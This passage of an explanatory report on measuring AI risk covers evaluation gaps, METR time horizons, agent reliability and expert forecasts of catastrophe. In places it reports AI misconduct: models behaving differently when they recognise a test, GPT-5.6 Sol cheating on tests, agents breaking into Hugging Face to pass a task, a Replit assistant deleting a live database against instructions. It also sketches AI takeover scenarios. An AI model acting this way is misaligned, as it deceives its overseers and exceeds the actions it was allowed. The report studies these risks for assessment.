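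An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, may be more worrying on that point. It described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms for it. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, where disruption could injure people, but the harm Anthropic described was theft and extortion.

Such reports can't show how common misuse is, because a company sees only what happens on its own service and catches only some of the misuse there. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

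### Why tests mislead in both directions

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an *evaluation gap*: results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The laboratory trial shows that tests can exaggerate dangers, although people often take the gap as a warning that tests miss them.

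Simplified tests usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. Examples include AISI's undefended networks and a virology exam in which every question has a known answer. Simplification can also remove help that a real attacker would have. Active Site's participants, for example, could not email an expert, ask a question on a forum or work with a friend.

Weak elicitation, a failure to get a model's best performance out of it, has the opposite effect: it makes the model look less capable than it is. To compare models over time, AISI limits each task in its narrower set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on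 the 32-step range, and performance was still rising at that limit.

People can also be poor at drawing out what a model can do. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one, and everyone had only four hours of training in using models. Yet the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

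Testers often switch safeguards off, as they did in Active Site's trial, to find the limit of what a model can do. The result overstates the danger from a product sold to the public with safeguards on, but may be about right for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. Safeguards may also make little difference to the danger. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

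A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; people scored 0.92. There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represented being in a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some cases.

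That finding suggests that tests of propensity can make a model look safer than it is. A model could also hide a capability by failing on purpose, but it cannot fake one it lacks, so a completed attack is hard to dismiss. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that behaves badly when it thinks nothing is real might behave better if it knew the truth. Mythos 5, for example, published its malicious package on the real internet after persuading itself that it was in a simulation.

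Developers grade many of these tests themselves. A company about to release a model benefits from a finding that the model is safe, while one seeking customers or investors may benefit from a reputation for building dangerously powerful models. Outside testing helps counter both incentives, and AISI's results confirmed that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models. But outside tests can still have ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund Active Site's trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though it had no authority over the design.

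Tests only cover attacks that someone has thought of. ExploitGym, for example, did not score the agents' most impressive feat, which was finding previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

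## Allowing for unreliable systems

A capability test shows what a model can do at its best, but the model often does worse. Many sceptics find this reassuring, because a system that bungles office work seems unlikely to carry out a serious attack. How reassuring it is depends on how many steps of the attack must succeed in a row and on the consequences of a failure.

### Chains and retries

Suppose a harmful task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent's chance of finishing is

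0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At 95% a step, the chance falls below 1%. Now suppose an agent fails at a task nine times in ten, but can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Its chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Both calculations are simplified. The first, which favours the sceptics, assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it caught and corrected nine mistakes in ten, each step would in effect succeed 99.9% of the time, and the agent would finish all 100 steps about 90% of the time. The second, which favours the concerned, assumes that attempts use no resources, are independent of one another and go unnoticed by the victim.

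Moving stolen money through a bank is close to a series of steps that must all succeed, since one odd transfer can get the account frozen. Making a virus is similar, although someone who ruins a culture can start again if they have the time and materials. Searching published software for flaws is much more like making repeated independent attempts, because a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, nobody sees it, and one success may be enough. Many attacks combine the two. An attacker can search for a flaw in private for as long as they like, but may get only a few chances to use it inside the victim's network.

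Detection limits those chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

s / (s + d(1 − s)).

An attacker who succeeds in 10% of attempts and keeps trying until detected has a 69% chance of eventual success if each failure carries a 5% risk of detection. That chance falls to 36% if the risk is 20%, and to 18% if it is 50%. A real defender would therefore greatly reduce the chance of success for a model like Mythos Preview, which completed the UK's undefended cyber range in only some of its attempts. Attackers can get round this by spreading their attempts over many victims, so that detection by one doesn't end the campaign.

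Attempts also cost money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. People working on the same problem had needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR has generally found that agents are good value on small budgets but worse than people on large ones.

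Attempts at the same task are also not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of a certain length. It always succeeded on about a third of those tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the mixed third, so it would raise the share of tasks completed from about a half to about two-thirds. METR normally runs each task only six times, though, and GPT-5 might have completed some of the tasks it always failed if it had been given a hundred attempts.

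### How METR measures a time horizon

That example comes from METR's work on *time horizons*, the most widely cited measure of what agents can do unaided. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance.

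A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them sooner. The people timed were new to the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. He treated a long task as a chain of small ones, with the same chance of failure in every minute of human work. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

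P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where *t* is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting the left side to 0.8 gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 × T₅₀.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the 15 minutes METR had measured.

It did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) lists that model's original 50% horizon as 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula predicts

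0.322 × 289 ≈ 93 minutes,

but METR measured 27. The 50% figure was very uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but even 110 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had let the failure rate change during a task. Hamilton used the formula

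P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the overall scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If *k* is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early and becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This table applies both versions to an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

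| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's measurement for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | None |

The falling rate accounts for much of the gap, but not all. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained the rest, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspects there is too little data on any single model. He also considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long.

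If the falling rate is roughly right, an agent could fail one in a hundred trivial tasks and still complete half the tasks that take a skilled person most of a morning. A ridiculous mistake on an easy question is therefore poor evidence that the agent can't do something long and difficult, though sceptics often make that inference.

### Readings at the top of the range

METR's readings rose quickly in 2026 and became much less precise. It put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not measure reliably above 16. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the same model's 80% horizon was about four hours.

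METR distrusts the top of the range because it had few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. The human times are also weak, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tests, so its 50% horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

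METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

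The results on open-ended tasks were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

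The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

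If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task that agents now complete half the time would reach 99% success in about 22 months with a constant failure rate, or about 37 months with Hamilton's falling rate. Agents might therefore remain unreliable for most of the next three years on tasks now at the edge of what they can do, but not on easier ones.

### From the benchmark to real work

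METR's original tasks were tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes METR's measure nearly worthless as a guide to the future. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: all can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake.

Companies have now published some figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

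These figures fit a falling failure rate better than a constant one. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so 46% would become 21%. The success rate for the longer tasks was 35%. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose what to give an agent and may hand over long tasks only when they look easy.

From such data, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on general capability scores would make these 80% horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from how tasks are timed, since an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. The rest suggests that real work is considerably harder for agents than benchmark tasks.

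That is good evidence against forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of any job. It is less clear what it implies about harm, because some harmful work resembles the benchmark tasks. An attacker can check automatically whether code breaks into a program, and agents improve fastest on tasks with automatic checks. Choosing a target or staying hidden for weeks takes more judgement, and one mistake can end the operation. On this evidence, agents should be much better at finding a way in than at running a whole campaign alone.

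### Reliability as a separate quality

A horizon reflects both whether an agent can do a task at all and how consistently it does it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They took four qualities from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. They then tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors.

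| Quality | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults, but many stumbled over new wording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in their results | Newer models' confidence matched their average success better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
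| Safety | Had a language model judge which rules an agent broke, and how badly | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The researchers average the first three qualities into an overall score. They keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

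The definition of consistency explains part of this result. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, it scores

(2p − 1)²

for that task. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds in four of the five gets 0.36. A model that learns to do a task most of the time therefore loses points. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure steadiness apart from ability. But it means that flat scores are compatible with agents that finish many more tasks than before. The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with a single set of supporting software.

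The more useful finding for assessing risk is that different uses require very different levels of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable as that person's replacement. Criminal uses require less reliability than either. A company that automates refunds needs nearly all of them to be correct, while a fraudster may profit from one success in a thousand. Unreliability therefore limits legitimate uses more than malicious ones, unless a failure exposes the criminal.

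### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Two members of that research team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a broader argument for expecting slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so faster progress in the laboratory need not bring faster effects on the world. They care most about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they don't think a system gains power merely by becoming more intelligent. People have to build products from the system, test them, change how organisations work, and decide what to let it control.

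They expect this to take decades where mistakes can do serious harm. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistics from decades ago. One exception, a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), showed why caution makes sense. It had looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Driverless cars took more than twenty years because developers couldn't risk crashes to train them. Even the rapid spread of chatbots was more limited than it looked. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

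*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The reply also argues that most of the danger depends on three adopters: governments, armed forces and the AI companies. The companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and could use them to build stronger ones.

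Evidence from 2026 supports the reply in the case of AI companies. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, says that agents' daily working time per researcher had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but the researchers used them anyway, presumably because they can easily discard bad work.

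Whether this makes AI advance faster is less certain. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. At OpenAI, researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the latest models.

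Outside the AI companies, Narayanan and Kapoor's account holds up better. When Mythos Preview set its record in May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in Faster, Please!, argued that such a result would not by itself persuade American firms to give agents control. Coding assistants have spread quickly, but a programmer usually reviews what they write. War fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. Mistakes in war kill people, yet the United States reportedly used AI to select targets for its opening attack on Iran instead of waiting decades.

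The essay is also less reassuring about misuse than about accidents. When a hospital or bank is slow to approve its own AI systems, it delays the harm they could do, but a criminal can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval. Institutions can slow that person down only through defences such as monitoring networks or screening orders for biological materials.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

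Sceptics usually present unreliability as a limit on what AI can do, but it also causes harm directly when people act on a wrong answer. This can get worse as a system improves, because people stop checking it. Suppose a hospital tool gets one answer in ten wrong, and the staff, who know this, check 95% of its answers. If checking always finds the error, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

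0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

A new version gets only one answer in a hundred wrong. The staff come to trust it and check 20% of its answers, so the share becomes

0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a tool can become ten times as accurate and yet let more mistakes through. If the hospital also uses the better tool more often, even more patients are affected.

The safety driver in Tempe was looking at her phone because the car usually drove itself. Lawyers have submitted citations to cases that a chatbot invented, an error they would have caught by looking the cases up. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The allegation that ChatGPT coached a woman with epilepsy off her medicine also concerns misplaced trust, with a far worse outcome.

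Users could check less without much danger if they could tell from an agent's confidence which answers to doubt, but the reliability study shows why they often can't. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help the user find the wrong ones. Recent models have become better at matching their confidence to their average success. On GAIA, they have not noticeably improved at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones, and some of the newest have become worse.

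An agent's failures can also lead it to do something harmful that nobody asked for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly discussing tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and the break-in began as a search for another way to pass.

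## Estimating harms that have no precedent

Incident counts, near misses and capability tests are all evidence about risk, but none gives the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. An assessor can estimate that probability in five main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Past events that resemble the feared one, and the time over which they could have happened | A base rate, such as a chance per year | Try other reasonable sets of events and see how far the rate moves |
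| Step-by-step model | A probability for each step on the path to harm | The probability of the whole path | Measure single steps, for example in a laboratory trial |
| Expert survey | The judgement of people who know the field | A median and a spread | Score the same people on questions with early answers |
| Forecasting tournament | The judgement of experts and skilled forecasters, who argue with one another | Forecasts on many questions, with reasons | Score the short-range questions as the answers come in |
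| Scenario analysis | A detailed account of how the harm could happen | A list of what would have to be true, often with no probability | Ask specialists to look for steps that could not work |

### Choosing past events to compare

The first method is only as good as the resemblance between the past events and the feared one. Take an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In 1977 a strain of influenza appeared that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to strains from the 1950s. One such event in about 80 years gives a base rate of

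1/80 = 1.25% a year.

If covid-19 also began with a laboratory accident, which nobody has established, the rate doubles to 2.5%. Counting only deliberate attacks leaves no epidemic of that size, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75% a year. Each choice is defensible, but they give quite different figures.

A takeover by AI has no close precedent. People worried about a takeover sometimes compare it to one species displacing another, while sceptics compare the warnings to earlier predictions of doom. An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) takes the sceptics' approach. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit.

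*AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) also compares AI to anthrax. It says scientists have long known that a gallon of anthrax could end human life if suitably distributed, yet that hasn't happened. Suitable distribution is the hard part, so anthrax is a fair example of a technology that has killed far fewer people than it could in theory. But unlike AI, anthrax has not been growing more capable every few months, so its record is a weak guide to AI's risks.

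### Multiplying the steps

A step-by-step model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used such a model to turn capability test results into risk estimates, with inputs from historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes. Righetti considered, for example, the possibility that AI would raise the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.

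Invented numbers show how such a model works. Suppose that five people a year seriously want to cause an epidemic, that 2% of them could make the virus, and that one in ten of those would succeed in starting an epidemic. The expected number of epidemics in a year is

5 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or one a century. If AI raises the 2% to 12%, the answer becomes 0.06, or about one every 17 years. A ten-point increase matters so much here because so few people had the ability before. The result is also proportional to the number of would-be attackers, which nobody knows.

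Sceptics used the same kind of reasoning against the extinction warnings of autumn 2026. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at RAND, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that these forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse.

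Suppose AI can kill everyone only if five things happen: developers build a capable enough system, it adopts an aim that involves killing people, it gets the physical means, it prepares without anyone stopping it, and the attack reaches everybody. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. Even if each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about 33%. So someone can think each step is likely and still have good reason to doubt that all five will happen.

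Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check, because a coherent story tends to feel more probable than it is. But the multiplication does not by itself support a low estimate. The result is ten times higher if each step has an 80% chance rather than a 50% chance, and few people could say which figure is closer for most of these steps. The result also changes when the steps affect one another, or when more than one route leads to the same harm.

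| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated steps at 50% | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Five unrelated steps at 80% | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Even odds that every step is at 80% or every step is at 20% | ½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ | 16% |
| Two steps at 50%, then an alarm that cuts the other three to 20% | 0.5² × 0.2³ | 0.2% |
| Two shared steps at 50%, then five separate routes of three steps each, all at 50% | 0.5² × (1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁵) | 12% |

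In the third row, each step still has a 50% chance overall, as in the first. The chance of catastrophe is five times higher because the steps have a common cause. For example, a system clever enough to obtain laboratory equipment is probably also better at hiding what the equipment is for. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the probability for each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

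In the fourth row, the same rule favours the sceptics. Richards and colleagues thought that each step gives people a chance to intervene. If so, the later steps become harder once the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying by 50% each time gives too high a probability.

The last row reflects a reply from people worried about AI risk. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a far more capable system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that it could use an automated laboratory instead. Closing off one route would leave the other. But however many routes there are, the chance in this example can't exceed 25%, because they all depend on the same first two steps.

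The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. An analyst who splits a 50% step into two should give each new step about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Giving each one 50% would halve the final estimate without justification.

People worried about AI risk can use the sceptics' arithmetic to support the opposite conclusion. If people stay safe only when five safeguards all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of disaster is 67%. Both calculations are valid, but they make different assumptions about whether a single obstacle is enough to stop a catastrophe or a single failed safeguard is enough to allow one. Multiplying the probabilities can't show which assumption is right.

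### Asking whether it could happen at all

Scenario analysis can help with that disagreement because it examines the obstacles. In 2025, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues used it to study whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, as he explained in Scientific American. They counted only complete extinction, and examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not quite impossible, and that nuclear weapons could not do it.

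According to Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, although a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. The essay also finds RAND's scenarios inconsistent. RAND considered it plausible that AI could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet with powerful greenhouse gases, and the essay questions why such a system could not also make more warheads. The main way to check a scenario is for critics to point to the exact step they doubt, as the essay does here.

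Vaguer scenarios are harder to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, written by a professor, ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and suggests that this is also roughly the order from least to most probable. The vaguest is that a superintelligence would use some method people cannot imagine.

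His ranking makes sense if each scenario excludes the others. But adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. "AI kills everyone somehow" must be at least as probable as "AI kills everyone with a virus", because the first includes the second. An assessor can therefore demand detail to test a claim, but should not treat the most detailed version as the most likely.

### What surveys of experts measure

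People often skip the steps and ask experts for the final number. In AI circles this number is called *p(doom)*, a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore expect very different outcomes.

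Estimates vary widely even when everyone answers the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites 1,321 AI researchers' answers to one question about the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no deadline, so the answers are weak evidence about risk over the next three years.

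The same study also collected estimates from language models. These averaged 10.2% and varied far less than the researchers' estimates, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates from newer models varied even less. Because the models learned from much of the same text, their estimates are far from independent, and their closer agreement does not make them more reliable than the researchers' estimates. The same caution applies to groups of experts who read one another's work.

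Experts may also share a bias. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. That could push estimates for AI too high, although long familiarity with a technology could just as well make its builders complacent. A survey alone can't show which effect is stronger, because that requires comparing the experts' forecasts with what happened.

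### The 2022 tournament and its accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, set out to make such a comparison possible. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on the main threats to humanity and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered questions about the near and distant future and tried to change one another's minds.

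The experts and superforecasters barely converged. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The institute examined their disagreement again in a smaller study in 2023.

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

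| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are bad misses, but they count as fewer than four separate errors because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have got them all wrong.

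The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

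Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the existing trend, still did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI benchmark results is a reason to give less weight to their low estimate, since they evidently misjudged how fast the technology was moving. That record doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because someone can correctly predict a model's benchmark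 score and still be wrong about whether the model will kill anyone.

The next large set of forecasting questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much narrower question. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters, who estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

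The institute then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached particular capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if a model could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but by April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already could.

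At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in three years is about 0.9%. At 1.5%, it is about 4.4%. The higher figure may not describe the current risk, because the forecasters may have been imagining a model with many other abilities that o3 lacked. They expected the test result years later, when AI in general would have been more advanced.

A later survey supports this caution. After o3 had passed the test, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would cause either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't cleanly show whether opinions changed, but they give little sign that experts had adopted the 1.5% figure.

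When the forecasters learned that novices in the laboratory trial had done no better with AI, the median risk estimate among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median would be 0.7%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would roughly double the initial estimate of 0.3%, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete all the other steps.

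The experts in the two surveys made opposite errors. Models matched top virologists on a written test years sooner than the experts expected. The experts then expected those models to help novices in the laboratory, but any help was too small to detect. A risk estimate that corrects only for the first error will probably be too high, and one that corrects only for the second may be too low.

The epidemic forecast is almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, that outcome will favor a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. The forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians show. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

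### The case against extinction probabilities

In their July 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction have even weaker foundations. Insurers can use past cases to estimate the chance of a car crash, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they thought that expressing it as a percentage gives it more authority than it deserves.

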